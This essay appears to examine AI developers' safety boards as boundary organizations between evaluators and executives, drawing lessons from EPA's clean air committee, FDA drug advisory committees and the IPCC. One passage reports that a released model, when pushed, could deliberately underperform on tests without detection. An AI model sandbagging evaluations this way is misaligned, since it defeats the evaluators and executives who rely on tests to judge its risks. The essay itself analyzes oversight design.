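# How AI lab safety boards mediate between technical staff and executive decisions

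## What boundary organizations are and how an AI safety board resembles one

A safety board is any standing group, officer or committee at an AI developer that reviews evidence about a model's risks and then advises or decides on the model's training or release. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tried some version of this. Board members sit between the technical staff who test models and the executives who decide what to do with them. Since the late 1990s, researchers who study science policy have called bodies in that position boundary organizations. A boundary organization works between experts and decision makers, includes people from both sides and answers to both. Most of the examples studied come from government and deal with matters such as air pollution, irrigation and climate treaties. A private company's safety board fits the definition well, except for the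 requirement that it answer to both sides.

### One release decision

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that had reached the company's Critical level for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, and had announced beforehand that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

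"Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers requirements in a safety framework when a model reaches it. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The model came with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, which is close to a safety case.

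A decision like this involves evaluators, a safety board and an executive. The evaluators write a report. They know how the tests went, how hard they pushed the model and what they had no time to try. With Astra, they knew that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. They want an accurate account of such findings to reach whoever decides. The safety board reads the report. Its members know the framework and how they applied it last time, and they want to give advice that the evaluators will recognize as true to the evidence and the executive can act on. The executive knows the launch schedule, the competitors and the cost of delay, but usually cannot check the evaluators' work, and wants a decision they can defend later.

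The technical question of whether a model crossed a threshold can't be fully separated from the executive's decision about whether to release it. OpenAI describes the threshold finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, and says it has treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Test results alone can't determine how much doubt should count as a crossing, so whoever decides that makes part of the release decision.

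### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the effort to draw and defend a line around science. Philosophers had long looked for the property that makes something scientific, such as Karl Popper's requirement that a theory be open to refutation. Gieryn instead studied who draws the line and where. *Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000) quotes his summary: "Essentialists do boundary-work; constructivists watch it get done." Scientists draw such lines to keep out fraud and pseudoscience and to protect their authority. The idea soon proved useful for studying another line, between technical questions and decisions for those in charge.

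Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the panels of scientists that advise US regulators, including one on air pollution. She found that panels and agencies negotiate the line between science and policy as they work. Guston reports her finding that making policy was harder when participants insisted on a clean separation and easier when they deliberately blurred the line. Miller (2006), in *Boundary Organizations*, adds, from the same study, that participants often worked hard afterwards to make it appear that science and politics had been separate all along. That is a reason to read any published account of a safety decision, including a system card, with care. An account that moves neatly from test to finding to safeguard may fairly describe what happened, or it may present a separation that was drawn only afterwards.

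Blurring the boundary also carries risks, and nobody has worked out how much is too much. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, names two dangers, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, ask how permeable the boundary should be. Researchers and decision-makers can't learn from each other if too little passes between them, but if the boundary dissolves, science risks politicization and politicians risk looking like mouthpieces for technicians. The same dangers exist in a company, where an evaluator may soften a finding because the launch date is fixed, or an executive may claim that the test scores settled the decision.

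### Guston's three criteria

David Guston, a political scientist, proposed that some organizations exist to keep this negotiation stable. His early case, in Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, was the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health, which handles the movement of discoveries out of government laboratories and into commercial use. The office steadied relations between politicians and scientists, he argued, by serving both of them well. In Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, he set out three criteria:

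1. The organization gives people the chance, and sometimes the incentive, to make and use objects that serve both sides.
2. People from both sides take part, usually along with professionals who mediate.
3. The organization stands between the two worlds and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

A boundary object is something that each side can use for its own purposes without agreeing on what it is for. Guston's example is a patent, which scientists can use to establish who made a discovery first and politicians can use to measure what research money has bought. A "standardized package" also changes how both sides work. For example, the technology transfer office at first negotiated each research agreement with industry separately, then wrote a model agreement that later projects could draw on.

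AI developers have both boundary objects and standardized packages. An evaluation report is a boundary object because evaluators use it as a record of what the model did and executives use it as proof that they asked. A safety framework is closer to a standardized package, since it specifies what evaluators should test for and commits executives in advance to consequences. Developers can also easily get both groups to participate by putting a research lead and a product executive in the same room.

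Accountability is harder. The county extension agent on the US High Plains, who brings university research on crops and water to local farmers, is a good example of what Guston had in mind. David Cash, who studied these agents for the workshop, found that an elected county committee helps set each agent's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing to the agent's employer, the state agricultural college. Agents therefore answer to the committee if they neglect the farmers and to the college if they neglect the science.

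### Why two principals matter

The reasoning behind the accountability criterion comes from economics. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or body to whom the agent must answer. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes a principal that has resources such as money but lacks the skill for a task, so an agent does it in return for some reward. The agent knows more than the principal, which creates two problems. The first is adverse selection, in which the principal may pick the wrong agent before the work starts because it knows too little about the candidates. The second is moral hazard, which arises afterwards when the principal cannot tell whether the agent is really doing the job.

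In 1884 John Wesley Powell, head of the US Geological Survey, told a congressional commission that lawmakers could not directly control scientific work by statute, because the people doing it had to keep modifying it. Similarly, an AI executive who has not run the tests cannot easily tell a thorough evaluation from a hurried one. The usual remedies are to monitor the agents doing the work, give them incentives, and have several compete. Braun and Guston add that principals, who delegate the work, can cheat too, by not delivering the resources they promised. An executive would do this by approving a month of testing and then allowing only a week.

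Most of this literature concerns one principal and one or more agents. Guston instead asked what happens when one agent has two principals who want different things. Each will object if the agent favors the other, so the agent's safest course is to produce work that both can use. He saw this in the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical subjects. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board, and the office responded with a strategy of neutrality. Having two principals kept the office from becoming partisan, but it did not stop a new Republican majority from abolishing it in 1995, a decision Guston attributes mainly to budget cutting.

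The Health Effects Institute is the workshop case closest to the AI industry, because one of its principals was an industry with products to sell. In the late 1970s, US carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. An executive at an engine company and an agency official persuaded both sides to fund an independent institute equally, at about $3 million each. Neither sponsor could have earned the same trust by funding the same scientists alone. The sponsors approve appointments to the institute's board of directors, which then acts independently and appoints the expert committees. One committee chooses and oversees the research. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute prints its critique with the investigators' report.

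### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, group the reasons good advice can fail under three headings. Credibility is whether people find the information technically sound and its sources believable. Salience is whether the information bears on the decision at hand and arrives in time. Legitimacy is whether people see the process that produced it as fair, unbiased and attentive to the interests of those affected. Each audience makes these judgments for itself, so an assessment that an agency finds credible may be worthless to a farmer. Cash and colleagues say advice needs a minimum of all three with every audience that matters, but admit they have found no formula for achieving this.

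Raising one often lowers another. Scientists in conventional plant breeding programmes kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that involving them would spoil the standard conditions their credibility depended on. The resulting crops did not suit local fields, taste or storage, and farmers had no reason to regard the process as theirs. The Health Effects Institute had a milder version of this problem. In 1993, National Academy of Sciences reviewers judged its research to be of high quality but short on relevance and timeliness.

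A safety board would face the same trade-offs. If product managers help choose the tests, the results will be relevant to the launch decision, but outsiders will wonder whether the managers chose easy questions. If the evaluators work in isolation until they are satisfied, their report may be excellent but arrive after the company has announced a launch date. Bringing in outside critics makes the process fairer, but it can also shift the discussion from whether to ship the model next month with the proposed safeguards to questions that nobody in the room has to decide. Relevance, credibility and fairness can also increase together. In southwest Nebraska, a computer model of the local aquifer improved in all three respects when farmers supplied questions, technicians supplied well data, and government scientists kept control of the modelling and peer review.

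Not everyone accepts the triad. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*

A study based on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in urban water management treats Cash and colleagues' criteria of credibility, salience and legitimacy as mainly a scientist's view of what matters. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing already fall under salience as Cash and colleagues define it, so the two lists differ partly in emphasis. Legitimacy, however, is notably missing from the new list. People who receive advice, such as an executive reading a safety report, may care less about a fair process than people who must live with the decision, such as the public.

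### Hybrid management

Clark Miller, a political scientist, thought Guston's account was too neat. His example was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, a forum of government delegates under the UN climate convention. The delegates were officially there to give expert advice, but Miller told the workshop that Guston and colleagues recorded that they acted more like a legislative subcommittee, asking others for advice, judging its worth and passing their judgments on.

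Much of their work concerned what Miller calls hybrids, which combine facts and values, such as the national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions. Research can establish how much methane a cow produces, but not which animals a country must answer for. At one point, Miller writes, the rules counted cows but not deer, on the argument that nations are responsible for farming but not for wildlife. But some deer are farmed, and US states control deer numbers through hunting licences. Hybrid management means combining the technical and political elements, separating them again to expose hidden assumptions, arguing over which part belongs to whom, and sending each open question to a body that can settle it.

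Capability thresholds are hybrids in this sense. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Researchers can study whether a model could contribute to such an event, but the figure of 50 deaths is a choice. A board member takes such a hybrid apart, as Miller describes, by asking which part of "the safeguards are sufficient" rests on test results and which part rests on a view about tolerable risk.

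His criticism of boundary organizations is that the concept assumes science and politics are two fairly uniform, self-contained worlds that someone needs to connect, when institutions differ a great deal even on the same side. At an AI developer, for example, biologists, security engineers and alignment researchers have different standards of evidence, and a chief scientist may also be an executive. Guston partly answers this criticism, since he never claimed that the line between science and politics was natural and describes boundary organizations as places where people keep renegotiating it. The criticism still applies to accountability, because an organization cannot answer separately to two sides unless someone can identify them.

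A related critique from international relations, *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, finds a mismatch between the boundary metaphors and how scientists, policy-makers and stakeholders actually interact through international organizations. It considers the politicization of science more likely than the scientification of politics. If the same is true inside companies, findings influenced by the launch plan are a greater worry than executives who defer too much to test scores.

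### The one-principal difficulty

Guston's mechanism depends on opposing authorities outside the boundary organization, and a company may have none. Evaluators and product executives disagree, sometimes bitterly, but both answer to the chief executive. If the chief executive also appoints the safety board, sets its budget and can replace its members, the board is accountable only to the chief executive. Even if it includes people from both sides and produces excellent reports, nothing in its position will stop it from drifting towards what the chief executive wants to hear.

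William Clark, who helped to organize the workshop, said in the discussion that Guston and colleagues published that a "very different set of things" is going on when a scientist produces information in secret for a boss. He thought that publicness mattered a great deal. Taken strictly, this view puts a confidential company board outside the subject, which seems too strong. Clark and colleagues later counted support for a single, fairly autonomous decision maker, such as a farmer or a minister, as one kind of boundary work. A board with one principal can therefore do boundary work, such as translating and mediating, without being a boundary organization, but it lacks the protection that a second principal gives.

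Cash and colleagues found that fishery managers generally trusted the science more when they had closer ties to the scientists, but those ties could make other people trust it less. Canada's scientific committee on Atlantic fish stocks was embedded in the fisheries department, and inshore fishermen, who were watching their own catches fall, saw it as subject to the department's politics. The stock assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet, and there was no comparable way to include inshore observations. The department later opened the process to more participants, and preliminary interviews suggested that trust improved. Similarly, a lab's chief executive could fully trust its in-house safety board while outsiders trust it little.

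A company's board of directors might serve as a second principal if it is independent of management. Regulators are another candidate, now that California and the European Union require developers to document how they manage severe risks, although the company, not the safety board, answers to them. Staff can resign or speak out, which gives them leverage but no authority over the board. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. That would strengthen the group but would not by itself give it a second principal, because the leadership could still replace members who vetoed its decisions.

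### Six questions to ask of a safety board

How far a given board escapes this difficulty depends on its rules and resources, and six questions bring out most of what matters.

1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? This identifies the principals. At the Health Effects Institute the regulator and the industry both had to accept the directors, and neither ran the institute afterwards.

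2. Who supplies the evidence? A board that sees only what a launch team sends it has the moral hazard problem in full. Organization matters too. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI gave biological and cyber risks to separate owners in existing teams, so that no single team held the whole picture. Someone then has to assemble it.

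3. What is the board's decision right, meaning what may it do by rule: advise, ask for more evidence, delay, require changes, or stop? The workshop participants agreed that good boundary organizations do not tell users what to decide, partly so that nobody can say "the techies made me do it". A safety board that recommends for or against release has already gone further than that.

4. Must those in charge explain an override, a decision that goes against the board's advice? Having to give reasons makes an override more costly, especially if someone other than the chief executive reads them. The rule does nothing about a bypass, in which the company decides without the review its rules call for, because then there is no advice to explain away.

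5. Does the board have its own staff? The Health Effects Institute's staff audit the research while it is under way. Members who review safety evidence on top of another full-time job will mostly have to take the evaluators' account, or the launch team's, as they find it.

6. What does the developer make public? A system card can describe the tests and safeguards in detail and leave out what the board advised. In that case a reader cannot tell a release that every member supported from one that went ahead over their objections.

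## US regulatory science panels on air pollution and drugs

US regulators have taken advice from standing panels of outside scientists for about half a century, and have sometimes rejected it. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) advises the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on how much pollution the air can safely contain. Advisory committees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote in public on whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell. In both cases the agency's leaders choose the advisers and make the final decision, roughly as a chief executive does with an in-house safety board.

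### The clean air committee's place in law

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA administrator to set national limits for common pollutants that are strict enough to protect people's health, with some margin for error. Research alone cannot determine the limit for fine particles, which are specks of soot and dust less than 2.5 micrometres across. The Supreme Court has described particulate matter as harmful at any concentration above zero, so the administrator has to judge how much risk is tolerable. The administrator may not consider cost in making that judgment, but states may when they plan how to comply.

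EPA once had an air quality committee with no basis in statute. The Surgeon General set it up in 1968 and EPA inherited it in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008). Morton Lippmann, who later chaired CASAC, recalled that the agency "did not necessarily feel obliged to follow the advice". EPA eventually abolished the committee over its members' objections, while they were drafting a report that called for a complete review of the agency's scientific documents.

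Congress gave the successor committee a firmer legal basis in 1977. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the EPA administrator appoints seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state air regulators. Every five years the committee must review the science and the air pollution limits and recommend any changes. Within these requirements, the administrator chooses his or her own advisers. The statute doesn't set the length of their terms or the grounds for removing them. It also doesn't cover the larger specialist panels that EPA has traditionally added for each pollutant, which had 22 members for particles and 23 for ozone in the mid-2000s.

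CASAC differs from most advisory bodies in that the administrator must publish reasons if a proposed or final limit departs in any important respect from the committee's recommendations. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to these limits, noted in an ozone case that the agency must also summarize the committee's findings alongside its proposal. Companies, states and health groups can sue over the final limit, so the administrator's explanation has readers looking for weaknesses in it.

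### How a closure letter settled disputes

In the 1970s, the EPA needed someone to vouch for its science. It was trying to regulate pollutants at doses too low for their effects to show up clearly, using new methods that industry and environmental groups attacked in open proceedings. Jasanoff (1992) argues in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* that the agency responded by increasingly defending its science on the procedures behind it rather than on the truth of particular facts. A committee's approval is one such procedural defence.

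CASAC gave that approval in a "closure letter". EPA staff wrote one document that summarized the science and another, the staff paper, that set out options for the limit. The committee criticized drafts and staff revised them, usually for several rounds, until the committee wrote that the documents were an adequate scientific basis for a decision. It then left the choice to the administrator. No law required the letter. The Congressional Research Service traces it to a 1979 memorandum that, according to committee staff, nobody formally approved. Even so, the committee issued closure letters before the administrator decided in every review before the one completed in 2006.

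Jasanoff's book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) treats this process as one of the more successful examples of scientific advice in US regulation. Members could influence the analysis while it was still being written, so they had settled many disagreements with the staff by the time they signed. The process faced a hard test in the early 1980s, when EPA learned that it could not trust a set of carbon monoxide studies of heart patients on which it had relied. The committee reviewed the remaining evidence with agency staff and accepted that it could still support limits close to the existing ones. EPA kept the existing limits in 1985.

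A closure letter was also a boundary object in Guston's sense. Staff could cite it as proof that their science was sound, and the administrator could pick any number in the range without seeming to defy the scientists. The ranges were often wide, so an administrator rarely had to overrule anyone. In 1997, for example, the staff paper recommended an annual limit for fine particles between 12.5 and 20 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and the administrator chose 15.

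### When the administrator overruled the committee

In 2006, administrator Stephen Johnson kept the annual limit at 15 micrograms, although CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. The committee had endorsed the staff paper in 2005, but its letters did not use the word "closure". This time it stayed involved, writing to Johnson after he proposed the limit and again after he adopted it to state unanimously that his decision did not provide an adequate margin of safety. The Congressional Research Service calls these steps unprecedented. For ozone, the committee recommended a limit of 0.060 to 0.070 parts per million, and in March 2008 Johnson chose 0.075.

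Meanwhile, in December 2006, EPA gave political appointees a part in choosing which studies to review and ended the committee's role in approving the staff's policy paper. Officials said they wanted faster reviews, which was reasonable because the agency had consistently missed the five-year schedule. But the change also weakened a committee that had just embarrassed the administrator. A new administrator restored the committee's review of the paper in 2009.

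The courts enforced the duty to explain to some extent. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the 15-microgram limit back because EPA had not adequately explained why it was protective enough, and in 2012 the agency lowered it to 12. In 2013 the court upheld the health-based ozone limit of 0.075, partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its recommended range rested on scientific findings and how much on its own view of acceptable risk. An administrator who rejects a scientific finding must give scientific reasons, but has far more freedom to disagree with a policy judgment. Advisers therefore have good reason to separate their findings from their policy judgments if they want their advice to be hard to dismiss.

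Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's commentary, repeats its writer's earlier claim that consistency with CASAC is "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". The ozone ruling shows that consistency is not always necessary. The commentary more persuasively suggests that administrations may fight over the committee's seats because judges give weight to its advice. An administrator who expects unwelcome advice can either prepare a defence for rejecting it or look for different advisers.

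### Changing the advisers

EPA began to change its advisory committees in 2017, when it barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on them. A federal court struck down that policy in 2020. In October 2018 the acting administrator, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the specialist panel on fine particles and left the seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to carry out the review alone. In April 2019 the members told the agency that they lacked some of the expertise the review needed, and asked it to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. EPA instead gave them a pool of consultants who answered questions in writing.

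A year after the dismissal, 20 of the former panelists met near Washington and did the review anyway, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They took public comments, worked from the same EPA documents as the official committee, and recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms. In 2020 they published their case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The administrator was legally required to explain departures from CASAC's advice, but could treat the former panelists' advice as one more public comment.

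The official committee split. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) recounts that some members thought the evidence linking fine particles to death and serious illness was still too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air was already cleaner than the limit required. Wheeler proposed keeping the limit at 12 micrograms and finalized that decision in December 2020. Like the members who wanted no change, he stressed the uncertainties, and he noted that average pollution across the main studies was 13.5 micrograms, above the limit. Because the committee had reached no consensus, he could side with some of his advisers without having to explain why he was rejecting a clear recommendation.

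President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, also replaced the committee, dismissing all seven members in 2021. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called this an unusual step and reported that two returned on the new committee. EPA staff then wrote a supplement covering studies published since the last review. The new committee agreed unanimously that the limit of 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. In January 2023 EPA proposed a limit between 9 and 10, and in 2024 it adopted 9, slightly below 9.3, the lowest average concentration at which a key US study had found harm.

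| Decision | CASAC's advice on the annual limit | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13–14 | 15 | 15 |
| 2012 | 11–13 | 12–13 | 12 |
| 2020 | No consensus | 12 | 12 |
| 2024 | Majority 8–10, minority 10–11 | 9–10 | 9 |

*Annual limits for fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre.*

It is unclear how much of the change between 2020 and 2024 came from new evidence and how much from new members. The D.C. Circuit notes that one of the two returning members had supported a standard of 12 in the earlier review, then concluded from the newer studies that it was inadequate. This points to the new evidence, but it is only one person's change of mind. The dismissed panelists, however, had arrived at 8 to 10 in 2019, before the supplement existed. Some of them also took part in the later review, so the matching ranges are not independent confirmation. They do suggest that a different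 set of qualified scientists would have given Wheeler different advice on much the same evidence.

### The dismissals of 2025 and their aftermath

On January 28, 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term, members of CASAC and of EPA's broader Science Advisory Board learned by email that the agency was "resetting" both groups, Michigan Public (2025) reported. EPA said it wanted to reverse the politicization of the two panels under the previous administration. Regan had justified his own dismissals in similar terms, as a way to "reverse deficiencies" in the first Trump administration's appointments, according to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*.

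CASAC's seats then stayed empty for more than thirteen months, although Reilly (2025), in *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers*, counted 64 nominees for the seven places.

During the vacancy, EPA tried to get rid of the 9-microgram limit without writing a new rule. It had told the D.C. Circuit, where industry groups and Republican-led states were challenging the limit, that it intended to replace the rule through the normal process. But in November 2025 it agreed with the challengers and asked the judges to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, places this in a wider pattern of asking courts to remove policies that the administration would otherwise have to repeal through public rulemaking. A new rule would have required the administrator to summarize CASAC's advice and explain any departure from it, while a court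 order would not. The request would therefore have had much the same effect as bypassing the committee, although no rule required CASAC to review a legal motion.

The current administrator, Lee Zeldin, filled the seats on March 9, 2026. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists a consultant, Tony Cox, as chair, two state regulators, an ophthalmologist, a statistician, and employees of a steelmaker and a manufacturer of carbon black. Cox had also chaired the committee that split over the limit before the 2020 decision. Zeldin promised "rigorous, independent" advice and emphasized that state regulators would have a stronger voice. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, noted that he chose none of the academic researchers who usually make up most of the committee, although many had been nominated. The ophthalmologist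 holds the seat that the law reserves for a physician. The law does not specify a field, but Joselow (2026) reported that for fifty years the seat had gone to lung specialists, heart specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution.

On June 26, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused EPA's request and upheld the limit. EPA had argued that the law required a "thorough review" of all the science before any change, including one made ahead of the five-year schedule. The judges held that this requirement covers only the scheduled reviews. They also found that EPA had adequately explained in 2024 why it departed from its 2020 decision, citing new studies, a different weighing of the old ones, and CASAC's unanimous view that 12 was too high. The members who gave that advice had by then been out of their posts for well over a year, but it still counted because it was in the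 public record and the court was willing to consider it.

The limit remained in dispute. In July a federal court in California gave EPA until February 6, 2027, to identify the areas that violate it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). On August 28 business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the June decision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026). EPA could also write a new rule. The duty to explain would then apply to the 2026 committee's advice, and the administrator would have little to explain if that committee gave him the advice he wanted.

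### FDA committees and their votes

*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares two of the ways the FDA has used outside scientists. An expert panel on sulfites, preservatives that had caused fatal allergic reactions, first recommended warning labels. It then held a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and researchers, decided that labels would not protect everyone, and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA followed the recommendation and met no serious opposition.

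For the sweetener aspartame, the agency used a panel that worked more like a court. Three scientists sat as judges, heard other scientists as witnesses and kept away from questions of policy. They concluded that the possible link to brain tumours needed more testing. The FDA disagreed and approved aspartame for certain uses without waiting for more tests. Jasanoff thinks the panel's strict separation from the regulatory decision made its advice less useful. Two cases can't prove that, and the sulfites panel may have had the easier problem, but they fit her account of CASAC, which also did well when it negotiated.

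Today's drug committees fall between these models. The FDA appoints the members, mostly academic physicians and statisticians, and usually includes a consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. The drug's maker and FDA staff publish briefing documents and present their cases, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses questions the FDA has written. Members then vote at the same time, so that nobody can follow the majority, and explain their votes aloud. The committee only advises, and agency officials make the decision and record their reasons.

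The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually agrees with its drug advisory committees, especially when their votes are positive. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) identified 409 meetings of human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's actions matched 88 percent of the 298 votes on approvals, new uses, withdrawals or safety measures. For new drugs, the agency granted approval after 97 percent of positive votes and rejected the drug after 67 percent of negative votes.

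Those figures do not measure the committees' influence, because agency staff and committee members read the same trial data and would often agree without consulting each other. The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to the committees and how to word the questions. The difference between positive and negative votes is still informative. A drug that loses the vote has about a one-in-three chance of being approved anyway, although some of those approvals may come after the company has supplied better data and so are not really overrides.

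### Aducanumab

The best-known override concerns Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later that year, with more data, the company announced that one trial had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

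The FDA's neurology committee met on November 6, 2020 to review aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The agency's clinical staff and Biogen had written a joint briefing document that favoured the drug, while an FDA statistician argued in a separate review that the evidence was too weak. The committee voted on four questions.

| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
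| Does the successful trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the successful trial serve as the primary evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab through a different legal route, accelerated approval. This route allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a biological marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced the marker, amyloid plaque. The FDA conceded that the data left the drug's benefit to patients uncertain, and did not claim that the committee had misread the trials. It argued that patients with a fatal disease and few treatments should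 not have to wait for certainty, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit, with results due around 2030.

Nobody had asked the committee about this. At the November meeting, a senior FDA official had told members that the agency was not using amyloid as a stand-in for effectiveness. The FDA could therefore say that it had accepted the committee's doubts about the clinical evidence and approved the drug on other grounds. To the members, the agency had failed to persuade them on the question it asked, then decided a different question without consulting them. The FDA overrode the advice they gave and, at least in spirit, bypassed them on the question that decided the approval.

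Three members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician and lawyer who later co-wrote the study of committee votes with Daval and Teng. Kesselheim called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The resignations drew attention to the votes but did not change the decision. In July the FDA narrowed the label to patients with mild disease, the group the trials had studied, and its acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of staff contacts with Biogen. In December 2022 the staff of two House committees published a report on the drug, whose brand name is Aduhelm. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* described the FDA's collaboration with Biogen as atypical and poorly documented.

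Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did more to limit the drug's use than the committee had. Biogen had set the drug's price at $56,000 a year. In April 2022, after its own review of the evidence, Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients received it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug and stop the confirmatory trial. The company said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

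The FDA's reasoning about amyloid looks better now than it did in 2021. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears plaques, slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial reported in 2022. That result makes it more plausible that removing amyloid helps, but it provides little evidence about whether aducanumab did, and Biogen never finished the trial that could have shown this. The committee's complaint holds whether or not aducanumab works, because it concerned the evidence available when the agency decided.

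### The freedom not to ask

The FDA does not have to convene an advisory committee. Under a 2007 law, before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not, and a short explanation is enough. Daval, Teng and colleagues found that the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. In January 2023, the agency granted lecanemab accelerated approval without a meeting. It consulted the neurology committee later that year, before granting full approval, and the members voted six to none in favour.

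In 2025 the FDA's leaders distanced the agency further from its advisory committees. In April the commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the FDA would keep employees of the companies it regulates off the committees wherever the law allowed. In September the head of its drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs because they were a lot of work for companies and staff. He also argued that the meetings had become redundant now that the agency was publishing its rejection letters. Those letters contain only the FDA's reasons for turning a drug down, so they don't help in a case like aducanumab, which the agency approved against the advice of its outside experts.

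Makary also began to hold "expert panels", whose members the agency picked for each meeting, outside the rules that govern standing committees. One met in July 2025 to discuss hormone treatment for menopause, and most of its members already favoured loosening the warnings. In November the FDA announced that it would remove the most serious warnings from those products. Many specialists had long wanted this, and the evidence may well support it. But a panel chosen for its known views adds little credibility to a decision, and people who disagree with the result have no reason to think the process was fair.

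The clean air committee (CASAC) is better protected against being ignored than the FDA's panels. When Johnson overruled it in 2006, he had to explain why, its members could respond publicly, and a court eventually found his reasons inadequate. The FDA's critics could cite public votes, but those votes gave them no similar way to force the agency to reconsider. Neither arrangement stops an agency from choosing more agreeable advisers, and the legal weight of CASAC's advice gives administrators more reason to do so. OpenAI would have the same weakness even if it had to publish its reasons for every override, because its chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

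## How IPCC working groups agree their summaries with governments

Governments help to word the advice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whereas the heads of the EPA and the FDA decide whether to take advice that other people have written. Two UN bodies set up the panel in 1988 to assess published research on climate change. Its members are countries, and volunteer scientists write its reports. Miller counts it as a boundary organization, and it has far more principals than the earlier examples, which had one or two.

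Of the panel's three working groups, Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. In each assessment round, every group produces a report of up to a few thousand pages and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. Scientists alone write the long report, but they must agree the summary with governments line by line.

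### From outline to accepted report

The rules that the IPCC (2013) follows divide the work into five steps.

1. A scoping meeting of experts and users, including people from governments, drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The working group's Bureau, a committee that governments elect, chooses among them and tries to balance scientific views, regions and gender.
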